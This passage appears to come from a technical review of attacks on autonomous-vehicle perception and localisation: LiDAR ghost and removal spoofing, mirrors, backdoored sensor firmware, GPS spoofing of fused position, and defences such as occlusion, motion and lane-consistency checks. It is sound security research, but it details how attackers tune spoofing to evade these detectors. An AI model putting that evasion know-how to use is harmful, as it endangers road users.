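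The cluster test also defends against this attack. A few well-placed points can raise the anomaly score, but the shadow also needs enough clusters of the right size to pass as a ghost's. The team calculated that an attacker who knows the classifier exactly would need to add at least 200 points. The calculation assumes a shadow with no clusters, but 14% of the real shadows in their data already contain some, so fewer added points might be enough for those. It also considers only how many clusters are needed, so it doesn't establish how well real laser equipment could carry out the attack.

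### The 200-point assumption

Both teams assume that an attacker can inject at most 200 points, within a horizontal angle of 10 degrees. Sun and colleagues chose this limit because it was the most their own equipment could reliably produce.

The limit matters because both defences depend on gaps between the false points, and a dense ghost would create its own shadow. In its usual mode, a LiDAR records only the strongest echo of each pulse, so every false point replaces the real point behind it. With enough false points, no rays appear to pass through the ghost, and the ground behind it looks empty.

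The number of points needed to fill the gaps falls quickly with distance. Hau and colleagues measured these averages in the KITTI data:

| Distance | Bare road, 2 m by 2 m | Car | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 859 | 2,040 | 455 |
| 10–15 m | 288 | 865 | 207 |
| 15–20 m | 196 | 405 | 99 |
| 20–25 m | 103 | 208 | 62 |

At distances of about 10 metres or more, 200 points are enough to imitate a pedestrian realistically. The team therefore claims protection only up to 10 metres, which a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers in 0.7 seconds. They add that no defence of this kind would work against an attacker who can match the sensor's point density.

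Sun and colleagues likewise concede that a ghost of around 1,500 points would probably be indistinguishable from a real car, and suggest that the autonomous vehicle should then make an emergency stop. Stopping is the safe choice if the object might be real, but it is also what the attacker wanted.

The limit soon became outdated. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) report that the number of false points demonstrated rose from about 10 in 2017 to 60 and then 200 by 2020. With better optics and electronics, they injected more than 6,000 in patterns of their choice, including the shapes of a car and a person. They attacked the Velodyne VLP-16, the LiDAR used in most earlier studies. It has 16 laser beams, while the LiDAR used for KITTI has 64, so a real car returns even fewer points from it than the table shows. They conclude that an attacker no longer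 needs to exploit a weakness in the detector to create a nearby ghost. By the reasoning of both defence papers, a ghost this dense should pass the checks those papers propose.

Other researchers have reached similar numbers. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, describes PLA-LiDAR, a laser attack that can inject thousands of points with the correct shape and location. Its developers also tested it while the attacker's car and the target were both moving.

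Newer sensors are harder to fool in this way. Sato and colleagues tested nine LiDARs and could inject a chosen pattern only into the VLP-16. Many recent models vary the timing of their pulses, so that an attacker can't predict when a false echo should arrive, or give each pulse a recognisable signature. These features were less effective than earlier researchers had hoped, but they make a detailed ghost much harder to produce. CARLO or Shadow-Catcher might therefore still help a car with such a sensor, but a car with a VLP-16 could not rely on either.

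### Objects that disappear

CARLO and Shadow-Catcher both check the boxes that the detector outputs. If an attack removes an object's points, the detector outputs no box for it, so neither system can check it.

Removal attacks also work on sensors that resist detailed ghost objects. Sato and colleagues found a method that doesn't depend on the timing of the LiDAR's pulses. It removed more than 5,000 points from a 10-by-10-metre area, enough to hide five cars. *WIP* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023), an early report on this work, describes removing over 72% of the points in an area of that size and hiding real vehicles.

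This method replaces the true distances with nearly random ones. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), the point cloud alone isn't enough to separate the false points from the genuine ones. Each ray still ends at a single point, so no individual reading breaks the ray rule. But neighbouring rays end at unrelated distances, which solid surfaces rarely cause over a large area. Software could probably detect that something is wrong, but it couldn't recover the missing cars.

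*You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2023) describes another removal attack, which leaves a gap in the LiDAR data. LiDAR software routinely discards echoes from very close to the sensor, so the attack creates false echoes within this range. The sensor keeps the false echo because it is stronger than the real one, and the software then deletes it. The attack affected up to 45 degrees of the view. Against a vehicle driving at 5 kilometres per hour, it removed 90% of an obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7%. It also reduced detection rates by 43% to 76% in three systems that fuse camera and LiDAR data, and it succeeded against CARLO.

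The resulting point cloud contains no impossible points, but it has an unexplained hole where both the obstacle and the ground behind it are missing, as if an invisible object had cast a shadow. Software often overlooks this. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) points out that LiDAR systems interpret a missing echo as the absence of an object, even though the pulse may have met a transparent or absorbing material. By the ray rule, a missing echo doesn't prove that the space is free.

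Cao and colleagues proposed two defences against their own attack. Fake Shadow Detection detected 91.2% of attacks but raised false alarms on 17.5% of normal data. The other defence, which uses the horizontal angles of the readings, detected every attack and raised false alarms on 0.02% of normal data. These results come from simulated and recorded examples of this attack, so they don't apply to a removal method that leaves no gap.

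### Mirrors

A mirror can hide an object from a LiDAR without leaving a gap that would reveal the attack. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, the researchers placed a traffic cone 4 metres in front of a LiDAR and put a 60 by 40 centimetre mirror between them. The cone's points vanished at all four angles they tried. The mirror sent the pulses to other surfaces, whose echoes looked like ordinary road. Autoware marked the cone's position as free, and CARLO had no box to test.

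Mirrors can also create ghost objects, which appear behind the mirror. With four mirror tiles, each 30 centimetres square, Autoware classified the ghost as a car with 65% confidence, and with six tiles confidence rose to 74%. In driving tests, the test vehicle travelled at 8 kilometres per hour, and every successful attack made it stop.

Whether such a ghost passes the occlusion checks probably depends on the mirror's size. The ghost is the reflection of a real, solid object, which blocks rays in the reflected scene as it does in the real one. Within the mirror's outline, the points therefore look like those from a solid object, and the ghost has a believable shadow. Rays that miss the mirror continue to the real background. If the detector draws a car-sized box around the ghost and the mirror covers only part of it, these rays can produce points behind the box, which CARLO might detect.

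The six-tile array was at most 90 centimetres wide, so from 5 metres away it covered about 10 degrees, compared with about 15 for a nearby car. In the team's simulations, the ghosts contained only about 25 to 200 points. A small mirror's ghost might therefore fail CARLO's test while a larger mirror's passes, but the study tested neither CARLO nor Shadow-Catcher.

The researchers also suggest a check that doesn't depend on geometry. Smooth mirrors and rough surfaces return light differently, so a network could use the strength and shape of each echo to recognise points produced by mirror reflections. They have not built it, and they say it would need a large LiDAR dataset with labelled materials.

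### A LiDAR that produces false data

The occlusion checks also assume that the sensor outputs what it measured. Hallyburton and Pajic (2026), in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, violated this assumption by putting malicious code inside a LiDAR. The code stays inactive until an outside signal triggers it, then adds or deletes points before the sensor sends its data. The manufacturer helped them modify the software for a closed test, so the study doesn't show that LiDARs on sale contain such code.

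An attacker with this access is not limited to 200 points and has no difficulty with timing. The code added human figures with empty regions behind them, like the shadows of real people. The spacing of the points was also nearly the same in proportion to distance, at 1.3 centimetres for a fake person 2 metres away and 2.3 centimetres for real people at 3.7 metres. In the longer of two recordings, a detector trained to find people identified the fake figure as a person in 77% of the frames.

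The researchers then tried the attack on an automated vehicle that also had working cameras. When fake people appeared in its path, the vehicle swerved and eventually abandoned its route. When the code deleted the points of a traffic barrel, the vehicle drove into it. Each was a single demonstration, and the study didn't measure how well any defence would work.

There is little reason to expect an occlusion check to help against malicious code running in the LiDAR. The code can write the fake object, the points around it and the empty ground behind it so that they all agree. It can also keep a fake person moving smoothly from one scan to the next, which would make motion checks less useful. Hallyburton and Pajic therefore recommend protecting the sensor's software first, for example by having the car's computer verify that the LiDAR is running approved code. They regard comparisons with other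 sensors as a second layer of defence.

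## Checking that objects move plausibly

An occlusion check uses only one LiDAR scan at a time. But real objects have mass and can't jump from place to place, so software can predict roughly where each object will be a moment later and compare the prediction with the new reading, much as control invariants do for a drone's own motion.

### How far an object can move between frames

Suppose a box labelled "pedestrian" moves 1.5 metres between two frames that are 0.1 seconds apart. Someone walking normally covers about 0.14 metres in that time. The box's speed is 1.5/0.1 = 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres per hour, and no human runs that fast. Either the label or one of the positions is wrong, or the software has confused two different people.

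Smaller discrepancies are harder to judge because boxes are never perfectly placed. If each box can be off by 0.2 metres, the speed calculated from two frames 0.1 seconds apart can be off by 0.4/0.1 = 4 metres per second, enough to make a walker look like a runner. Calculating speed over a longer track reduces this error but delays the result. Over half a second, the error is up to 0.8 metres per second.

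An object's apparent size is also constrained. A car that moves from 30 metres away to 28 looks 30/28 times as wide in a camera image, an increase of about 7%. A box that doubles in width between two frames can't come from the same car.

Attackers often need consistency across frames for their own purposes too. A tracker links the detections of one object over time, and a prediction module extends its path into the future. According to Zhang and colleagues, an attack on tracking can succeed even if it fails in some frames, because the tracker fills the gaps, but an attack on prediction has to work in every frame. If an attack has an independent 90% chance of working in each frame, it has only a 35% chance of working in ten consecutive frames. But a consistent attack can achieve more. A ghost object at medium range that seems to be moving into the car's path can cause hard braking, so the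 attacker doesn't need to place false points within 5 metres of the sensor.

### Predicting where a LiDAR object should be

You, Hau and Demetriou (2021), in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, treat motion as a physical invariant. Their system, 3D-TC2, works as follows:

1. A network called MotionNet takes the previous 20 scans and predicts the current scene as a grid seen from above. It labels each cell as vehicle, bike, pedestrian, other or background.
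2. An ordinary detector finds objects in the current scan.
3. The software projects each detected box onto the grid and finds the most common label among the cells it covers.
4. If that label differs from the detector's, the software flags the object as a possible ghost.

A ghost that has just appeared has no history, so the cells under its box should mostly say "background".

The team used ten driving scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset, and added a fake object of at most 200 points to each of 362 scans, about 8 metres ahead of the car. The system flagged over 98% of the fake cars that had fooled the detector, but only 57% of the fake pedestrians with one detector (PointPillars) and 47% with another (SECOND). The team blames MotionNet's poor recognition of small objects. That would explain false alarms for real pedestrians, but a fake pedestrian that is absent from earlier scans should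 leave its cells marked as background however poor the recognition is, so the misses are still partly unexplained.

The system flagged 95% of fake cyclists with PointPillars, but this figure is misleading. In normal scans, MotionNet labeled only 12 of the 989 cells inside nearby cyclist boxes as "bike", so a rule that follows the most common label would flag nearly every real cyclist too.

The threat model assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the check, but every test put the ghost into a single scan. Twenty scans in this dataset span about a second. If an attacker keeps a ghost in place for that long, the ghost becomes part of the history that MotionNet uses. You et al. cite earlier work that tracked a moving car while spoofing its LiDAR, and leave attacks on consecutive scans to future research.

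### Matching points between scans

Boxes are a weak basis for comparison when they fit badly, as they often do for small objects. *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compares the points themselves instead.

The method first estimates how every point moved between two scans. It fits a small neural network afresh for each pair of scans, minimising

L = C + 2K.

C is the sum of squared distances between each moved point and the nearest point in the next scan. K is larger when points in the same cluster move differently from one another. Without K, false points in the next scan can attract points from real objects and distort the estimated motion.

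The software then moves the points from the last ten scans to where they should be now, which gives a dense picture of the expected scene. It merges this picture with the new scan, groups nearby points into clusters and deletes every cluster that contains an old point. The remaining clusters contain only points from the new scan. Their score averaged 4.3 in normal scans and 35.3 in attacked ones, and the alarm threshold is 15.

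Cho and colleagues compared ADoPT with 3D-TC2 and with CARLO, the occlusion check from 2020, on fake objects of up to 200 points:

| Check | Normal scans flagged | Fake cars detected | Fake cyclists detected | Fake pedestrians detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47.2% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 19.6% | 98.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% |
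| ADoPT | 4.5% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% |

CARLO flagged normal and attacked scans about equally often, so here it did no better than chance. Its designers developed it on data from a 64-beam LiDAR, while nuScenes used a 32-beam one. The sparser scans may explain much of the difference from its earlier results.

ADoPT's advantage for pedestrians is large, but its false alarm rate is still high for use in a car. At ten scans per second, a 4.5% rate means one false alarm every 2.2 seconds on average. For sparser ghosts of up to 64 points, the false alarm rate rose to 9.3% and the detection rate fell to 85.4%. The team also chose different clustering thresholds for the two kinds of ghost, but nobody would know in advance which kind a real car would face.

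A bigger obstacle is that the check is slow. It takes 2.1 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 29 metres. A coarser version takes 0.7 seconds and keeps about 87% of the accuracy. Both versions are too slow to stop a car from braking for a ghost object 8 metres ahead.

ADoPT can also miss ghosts that touch real objects, because their points merge into one cluster. Cho and colleagues consider this mostly harmless, since the car has to avoid the real object anyway. This reasoning is less convincing if the ghost extends from a parked car into the lane.

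As with 3D-TC2, the tests covered only ghosts that appear in a single scan. If a ghost persisted into the next scan, its earlier points would be part of the history, so the software would treat its cluster as genuine and delete it. The team proposes removing detected ghosts from each scan before using it as history. But with a delay of 2.1 seconds, about twenty more scans would arrive before the software had cleaned the first.

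### Testing whether an object moves like its label

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes PercepGuard, which looks for real objects with the wrong label, whereas the two LiDAR checks look for objects that shouldn't exist. For example, an attacker might mount a screen on the back of a car so that the vehicle behind labels the car "person" and brakes on a motorway. The screen may make the car look like a person to the detector, but it doesn't change how the car moves.

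PercepGuard uses the track that an ordinary camera system already produces, a sequence of boxes each with a position, height and width. A recurrent network, which updates an internal summary with each new box, predicts a label from the track alone. PercepGuard raises an alarm if this label differs from the detector's. The network learns, for instance, that pedestrians have tall, narrow boxes that usually drift towards the edge of the image as the car approaches, while a car ahead has a wide box that tends to stay near the centre.

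The team trained the network on about 5,000 tracks of cars, buses, trucks, bikes and pedestrians from BDD100K, a collection of American driving videos. The network wrongly flagged 5% of normal objects. Its accuracy levelled off after about five frames, which the team equated to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. But the test videos had only five frames per second, so five frames covered almost a second. At 30 frames per second, objects would move much less between frames, and the network might need more frames.

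Attackers who ignored PercepGuard almost always failed. The team then built an adaptive attack that changes the label and the shape of the boxes together. When one car follows another at the same speed, the car in front hardly moves in the image, like a pedestrian in front of a stationary car, so the attacker only has to make the wide box look tall. To rule this out, the team gave the network the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object, using data from a driving simulator. The table gives results for the largest patch, 60 by 60 pixels in a 416-by-416 image. An attack counts as successful if it changes the label and avoids detection.

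| Data given to the network | What the attacker controls | Changed labels detected | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes (real videos) | Camera, ignoring PercepGuard | 100% | 0% |
| Boxes (real videos) | Camera | 85.7% | 12.6% |
| Boxes and speeds (simulator) | Camera | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Boxes and speeds (simulator) | Camera and LiDAR | 97.9% | 1.9% |
| Boxes and speeds (simulator) | Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% | 13.3% |
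| Boxes and speeds (simulator) | All three | 72.7% | 24.8% |

The car's own speed matters most because the change in box size already indicates much of the relative speed. The speed sensor is also hard to fool, since an attacker needs equipment within a few centimetres of the car.

The improvement from 86% to 99% is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the data also changed. The paper's summary also combines a 5% false alarm rate with 99% detection of adaptive attacks. The 5% comes from the real videos without speeds, whereas the false alarm rate in the simulator was about 8%.

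In road tests with a screen or projector, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. Both failures happened when the two vehicles were moving at 2 miles per hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. These tests used patches equivalent to 20 by 20 pixels. The team estimates that the larger patch in the table would require a screen of about 120 inches.

### Comparing claims with the camera image

The first three checks each cover one type of attack, but *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses a single method for several types. It finds distinctive points in the camera image, such as corners, and calculates their 3D positions from successive frames. It then predicts where each point should appear in the next frame and measures the average error.

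To test a detected obstacle, PhyScout assigns the claimed distance to the image points inside the obstacle's box. Suppose the detector reports a car 10 metres ahead, but the box contains a kerb 40 metres away. After the camera moves forward by 1 metre, a point 200 pixels from the image centre should move outwards by about 22 pixels if it is 10 metres away, but only by about 5 if it is 40 metres away. This mismatch shows that the reported car is not there.

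Hidden and misclassified objects need the opposite test. If a box disappears but the points that were inside it keep moving as predicted, the object is probably still there. If a car's label changes to "bird" while its points keep moving as before, the new label is suspect. PhyScout also applies its error measure to the vehicle's estimated position.

In a simulator running Apollo, PhyScout detected all five kinds of attack tested, within 55 to 75 milliseconds. A false detection took 208 milliseconds to reach Apollo's control commands, so there was time to intervene. PhyScout needs no graphics processor and used about 8% of the computer's CPU capacity while the car was moving. But the team had set each alarm threshold between the values from normal and attacked runs in five scenarios, so these results in similar conditions are weak evidence of how the system would perform on unfamiliar roads.

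In both adaptive tests, the team tried to increase the prediction error, which could cause false alarms or conceal a hidden object. They did not test reducing the error, which an attacker has to do to protect a ghost. In one recorded scene, the team had to move more than 62% of the image points to affect the result. Patches of up to 96 by 96 pixels, optimised against PhyScout, left the average error below 5, while the alarm threshold for obstacles is 10. However, the team placed these patches at random across the whole image, and a patch on the hidden object itself might affect a much larger share of the relevant points.

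In a small physical test, an indoor robot drove towards printed stop signs at 1 metre per second, and PhyScout detected every attack without a false alarm. Xu and colleagues exclude heavy fog, very dim light and attacks that alter large parts of the scene.

### New, slow and stationary objects

A child who steps out from behind a parked van has no history either, so a check that flags ghosts by their lack of a past would also flag the child, and ignoring the detection could be fatal. The place where an object first appears gives some evidence of whether it is real. A person running at 8 metres per second covers 0.8 metres between scans 0.1 seconds apart, so a real person in the open must have been within 0.8 metres of the same place one scan earlier. The child first appears at the edge of the van, whereas a ghost may appear in space that earlier laser pulses had crossed. None of the four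 systems checks for this difference. You et al. advise that cars prioritise avoiding a collision when the check might be wrong.

A slow attack can create false movement that is entirely plausible. If an attacker shifts the measured position of a car sideways by 0.1 metres per frame at ten frames per second, the car appears to move sideways at 1 metre per second, an ordinary speed for changing lanes, and to cross a 3.5-metre lane in 3.5 seconds. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifts boxes slightly to cause wrong predictions of a vehicle's path. PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes. The attack leaves the label correct, so the track and the label still agree.

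An attacker can make an object appear to move without sending a changing signal. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a fixed pattern on an object shifts the object's detected 3D box as the viewing angle changes. The shifts are consistent over time, and in tests on public datasets they led to unnecessary braking.

Attackers can also design a track to match a false label. In *FlyTrap* (2025), one version of an attack on camera systems that follow a moving target reduced PercepGuard's detection rate to 2.8%, below its 5% false alarm rate for normal objects. This test used the version of PercepGuard that receives only boxes, so it doesn't show that the attack would defeat the version that also receives speeds. *VOGUES*, a later defence than PercepGuard by some of the same researchers, may be harder to evade. Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) report that adaptive attacks on it need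 perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on object tracking.

These checks have little to test when an object is stationary. A stop sign moves through the image as the car's own motion predicts, with or without stickers on it. Its label can reveal an attack only by changing. In one case study in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024), a system reads a sign as "stop" for three frames and then as a speed limit. A language model that receives seven frames can identify the contradiction. If the stickers work from the first frame, there is no contradiction. PhyScout's label test has the same weakness because it requires the label to change. You et al. say their check would also miss an object that was already hidden when the car first approached it.

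### What happens when a car remembers a sign

The sign readers in most of the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested keep a sign in memory until the car has passed it, whereas an ordinary tracker typically drops an object within three seconds of last detecting it.

This makes it much harder to hide a sign than to invent one. Suppose the car has n chances to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds at each one with probability p, independently of the others. Hiding a real sign requires all n attempts to succeed, which has probability pⁿ, while inventing one requires at least one success, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p = 0.5 and n = 10, the attacker hides a sign 0.1% of the time but invents one 99.9% of the time.

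Real frames aren't independent, since stickers may fail at a certain distance, but Wang and colleagues also found large effects with their own measures. Some published hiding attacks had success rates of about 50% to 90% by the usual measures. When they took memory into account, the rates fell to 6.6% or less, even for attackers who knew everything about the network. Some improvements that had seemed to raise an attack's success rate by more than 20 percentage points raised it by only about one.

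The memory stores a false sign as readily as a real one, so it isn't a consistency check. A designer could require three consecutive detections before the car stores anything. If an attack produces a false sign in 10% of frames, this rule would reduce its chance of success over ten frames from 65% to 0.7%. But the rule would also make real signs easier to hide. An attack that suppresses a real sign in 90% of frames would succeed 99.3% of the time over ten frames, instead of 35%.

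## Using position and maps when position can be spoofed

A car's memory of a sign begins when the camera first detects it. With a high-definition (HD) map, which records where the lanes, traffic lights and often the signs are, software can predict what the camera should see before that first detection. It does this using the car's pose, meaning its position and heading. In the OpenStreetMap experiment, location only shortened the list of possible signs, but with an HD map, software can also predict where in the image an object should appear.

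### From the map to the camera image

Wu, Amenta and colleagues (2023), in *aUToLights*, describe how the University of Toronto's automated car does this for traffic lights:

1. Look up the mapped lights within the camera's range.
2. Use the car's pose at the moment of the photograph to convert each light's map coordinates into a position relative to the camera: X metres to the right, Y metres down and Z metres ahead.
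3. Convert this position into pixels. If f is the focal length in pixels and (c₁, c₂) is the image centre, the light should appear at u = fX/Z + c₁ and v = fY/Z + c₂.
4. Pair the predicted boxes with the detected ones so that the total difference in position and size is as small as possible. The software forbids pairs that are too far apart or show different types of light.

A mapped light without a detection, or a detection without a mapped light, is a conflict between the map and the camera.

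Some pose errors disturb this comparison much more than others. Suppose f is 1,000 and a light is 30 metres ahead and 4 metres above the camera. Estimating the position 1 metre too far to the left moves the predicted box by 33 pixels, and a heading error of 1 degree moves it by about 17. A 1-metre error along the road moves it by only about 5 pixels, or 19 when the light is 15 metres away. *Coarse-to-fine Semantic Localization with HD Map for Autonomous Driving in Structural Scenes* (2021) reports the same pattern for map features in general. *Self-Calibration of the Offset Between GPS and Semantic Map Frames* (2021) therefore uses lane markings mainly to correct sideways position and traffic lights to correct position along the road.

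The comparison also needs a generous tolerance. *TLD-READY* (2024) notes that camera calibration, localisation and maps are inexact, so systems that project mapped lights into the image have to search large regions of it. These systems also work only on annotated streets, and few maps record how high the lights hang. A large search region lets large position errors go undetected. At 30 metres, a tolerance of 100 pixels hides a sideways shift of 3 metres.

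### Looking for traffic lights in the wrong place

Tang, Shen and Chen (2021), in *Fooling Perception via Location*, demonstrated how a shift of that size can affect Apollo's traffic light detection. Apollo projects the mapped traffic light into the image and searches only a cropped region around it. If it finds several lights, it uses the one closest to the predicted position.

In a simulator test of Apollo, the next junction had a red light and the junction beyond had a green one. Shifting the satellite position sideways by 3 metres moved the search region off the red light and onto the green one, and the car drove through the red light in all five runs. Shifts of 2 metres or less had no effect, because the region still contained the red light. In a second scenario the nearer light was green, and a shift of 5 metres left no light in the search region. The map still listed a light at the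 junction, so the car stopped and stayed there.

The camera image was accurate throughout. Apollo used the map to locate the traffic light in the image, but not to check the light it detected. A size check might have exposed the error, because traffic lights come in standard sizes and the distant green light would have looked too small to be at the nearer junction. Wu and colleagues already estimate distance from apparent size, but only for lights that are missing from the map.

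These tests used Apollo's satellite-only mode, in which false signals completely control the estimated position. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with this control could move the car's estimated position to a road without traffic lights. Most highly automated cars combine several position sources, so the attack matters for them only if false satellite signals can also shift the combined estimate.

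### How position sources limit one another

Civilian satellite navigation signals carry no authentication, so a receiver can't distinguish a strong imitation from a genuine one. Other sources of position have different weaknesses.

Wheel speed and inertial readings don't depend on signals from outside the car, but they measure only motion, so errors build up in any position calculated from them. At 20 metres per second, a 1% wheel-speed error adds 12 metres of position error in a minute. A constant acceleration error of 0.05 metres per second squared adds 2.5 metres in ten seconds and 90 metres in a minute.

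LiDAR map-matching finds the pose at which the current scan best fits a stored map. It gives an absolute position, often to within centimetres, but is less reliable in rain or fog and when the surroundings have changed since the map was made.

Each pair of sources supplies an invariant. The distance between two satellite positions should equal the distance the wheels covered, and both positions should agree with those found by matching LiDAR scans to the map. A 5-metre jump in a tenth of a second is inconsistent with the wheel measurements, but the wheel sensors' own error could explain a drift of 5 centimetres per second. Only another absolute position source, such as the LiDAR match, can expose that drift.

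Attackers can also interfere with inertial sensors. In *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain that sound near the resonant frequency of an accelerometer or gyroscope can produce false readings. They conclude that sensor fusion is not a complete defence.

### SAVIOR's accumulated-error test

The control invariants of Choi and colleagues rely on linear equations and a fixed time window. Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, replaced both parts. For cars, they use the "bicycle model", which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel:

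β = arctan(lᵣ tan δ / (lᵣ + l_f))
dx/dt = v cos(ψ + β)
dy/dt = v sin(ψ + β)
dψ/dt = (v/lᵣ) sin β
dv/dt = a

Here x and y give the position, v is the speed, ψ the heading, δ the steering angle and a the acceleration. The symbols l_f and lᵣ are the distances from the car's centre of mass to its front and rear axles, and β is the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel. If both distances are 1.4 metres, a car travelling at 10 metres per second with its wheels turned by 4 degrees should change heading by about 14 degrees per second. Readings that put it on a straight path contradict the model.

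Drones need twelve equations. The team fitted the unknown quantities, such as mass and rotor thrust, to recorded missions.

While the vehicle moves, a Kalman filter, which combines predictions with noisy measurements, uses the equations to predict the next reading. Let rₖ be the difference between the k-th reading and its prediction. SAVIOR keeps a running score, known as CUSUM (cumulative sum):

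Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − b).

The constant b allows for ordinary error, and the system raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. With b = 0.2 and τ = 1, a steady error of 0.5 adds 0.3 per reading and triggers the alarm at the fourth reading. A single error of 0.9 adds only 0.7, and S then falls back to zero as errors return to normal. Unlike a fixed window, S has no scheduled reset that could split an attack into parts that are each too small to trigger the alarm.

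Quinonez and colleagues tested SAVIOR on a drone, a drone simulator and a model car, using software to replace the true readings with false ones. SAVIOR detected a false satellite position after 0.2 seconds, and a half-metre shift in the car's measured distance from a painted line after 0.1 seconds. For the drone, it detected nearly all attacks with a false alarm rate below 2%. The team's version of the older method had a false alarm rate of about 40% when set to detect as many. SAVIOR used about 5% of the drone's processor time and 2% to 2.5% of the car's. Simulated gusts of wind caused false alarms, which a wind sensor could reduce.

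The analysis also covers an attacker who knows the model and keeps the score exactly at τ. The first false reading can differ from the prediction by τ + b (1.2 in the example), and each later one by b (0.2). The total deviation can grow larger, because each prediction starts from an estimate that earlier false readings have shifted.

SAVIOR reduced the damage from such attacks but did not prevent them. When an attack falsified a drone's altitude reading for 20 seconds, the older detector raised no alarm and the drone crashed. Under SAVIOR, the attack changed the drone's altitude slowly, and the drone returned to its target height afterwards. SAVIOR also allowed a smaller maximum deviation in a 35-second comparison. Neither test shows how much deviation an attack lasting several minutes could cause.

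The method works much less well on full-size cars. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, adapted SAVIOR to recordings of real drives and found it only slightly better than random guessing. The bicycle model ignores tyre grip, air resistance and the slope of the road. On one recording with many turns, its predicted position was off by 1.08 metres on average after a second. An attack on a drone may aim for a deviation of 50 metres, but a shift of half a metre can take a car out of a narrow lane. The team was promoting a rival defence, so the comparison isn't neutral, but a model with errors that large can't reliably detect such a small shift.

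### When fusion rejects the accurate sensor

A check against LiDAR map-matching should be more precise. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, studied Apollo's fusion software, which uses a Kalman filter to combine satellite positions, inertial readings and LiDAR matches. In one dimension, the filter holds an estimate x with variance P. A new measurement z with variance R changes the estimate to

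x + K(z − x), where K = P/(P + R).

The filter treats the measurement as an outlier if (z − x)²/(P + R) exceeds 3.841, which happens to about 5% of genuine measurements.

This protection depends on the filter's uncertainty. Suppose satellite positions have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If the filter's own standard deviation is 5 centimetres, it accepts differences of up to 22 centimetres and moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards the new reading. The largest false reading it accepts therefore shifts the estimate by about 4 centimetres. If the filter's standard deviation rises to 30 centimetres, it accepts differences of up to 62 centimetres and moves its estimate nine-tenths of the way, so a false reading can shift the estimate by up to 56 centimetres.

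LiDAR usually corrects the shifts caused by spoofed satellite positions, because Apollo receives five LiDAR matches for every satellite position. With simulated noise-free sensors, the most damaging ten-second attack found moved the position estimate by less than 8 centimetres. On a real four-minute recording, 76% of the attacks failed to move the estimate by the 0.9 metres needed to force a car off a local road.

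But 14% of them exceeded 2 metres, and in those cases the deviation grew exponentially. The false satellite positions had moved the estimate so far that the accurate LiDAR positions failed the outlier test, and the filter rejected them. The team calls this the take-over effect. It was most strongly associated with periods of unusually high uncertainty in the filter or the LiDAR matcher.

An attacker can't see these uncertainties, so the team's attack, FusionRipper, involves following the car until its movements reveal such a period. On six recordings, with the best attack settings for each, attacks lasting up to two minutes shifted the estimate far enough to put the car off the road at least 97% of the time and into oncoming traffic at least 91.3% of the time. Settings chosen beforehand succeeded 84.2% and 80.7% of the time on average, respectively. Random false positions, tested on one recording,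 succeeded only 3.7% and 0.2% of the time.

The team altered recorded data instead of attacking a moving car. They had no HD map for five of the six recordings, so they assumed perfect LiDAR matches, which should have made the attack harder. Zhang and colleagues make the more general point in their survey that a false reading affects later stages only if it dominates the fused result.

### Comparing the position with the lane

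The 2023 study by Shen, Luo and colleagues proposes a defence, LD3, that compares two measurements of the car's distance from the centre of its lane. One comes from the fused position and the map, and the other from a camera that detects the lane lines. LD3 accumulates the difference between them in the same kind of score that SAVIOR uses, with b = 0.6 metres and τ = 0.1 metres.

The camera measures the distance separately in each image, so small undetected errors can't accumulate as they can in SAVIOR. The team calculated that a stealthy attacker could shift the car by at most 0.7 metres, about enough to touch the lane line. If the attacker also exploited camera errors, the limit rose to 0.99 metres for an average error and 1.29 metres for a rare one. The worst case is one centimetre short of the 1.3 metres that the team counts as a successful attack on local roads.

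LD3 detected all 562 attacks on recorded drives without a false alarm, but the team had chosen b and τ using the same recordings. Steering also can't change the car's path in a recording, so the team moved the fused position to one side and the camera's measurement by the same amount to the other, which doubles the disagreement between them. In a real car, steering tends to bring the fused position back to the lane centre, so only the camera's half of the disagreement remains.

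Tests in which the car steered itself avoid this problem. LD3 detected every attack in four simulated driving scenarios, each run ten times, and the car always stopped within its lane. It also worked on a full-size test vehicle at up to 4 metres per second, but in that test the team calculated the lane measurement from the true position instead of using a camera.

Detecting the attack was not enough to keep the car in its lane. On one motorway recording, when the car braked after the alarm but still steered by the fused position, the attack succeeded in over 75% of cases. LD3 therefore combines the fused position with the lane detector's measurement while it brakes, giving less weight to whichever has the larger accumulated deviation from the lane centre. This also limits the harm if the attacker fools the lane detector instead. The team did not consider simultaneous attacks on both.

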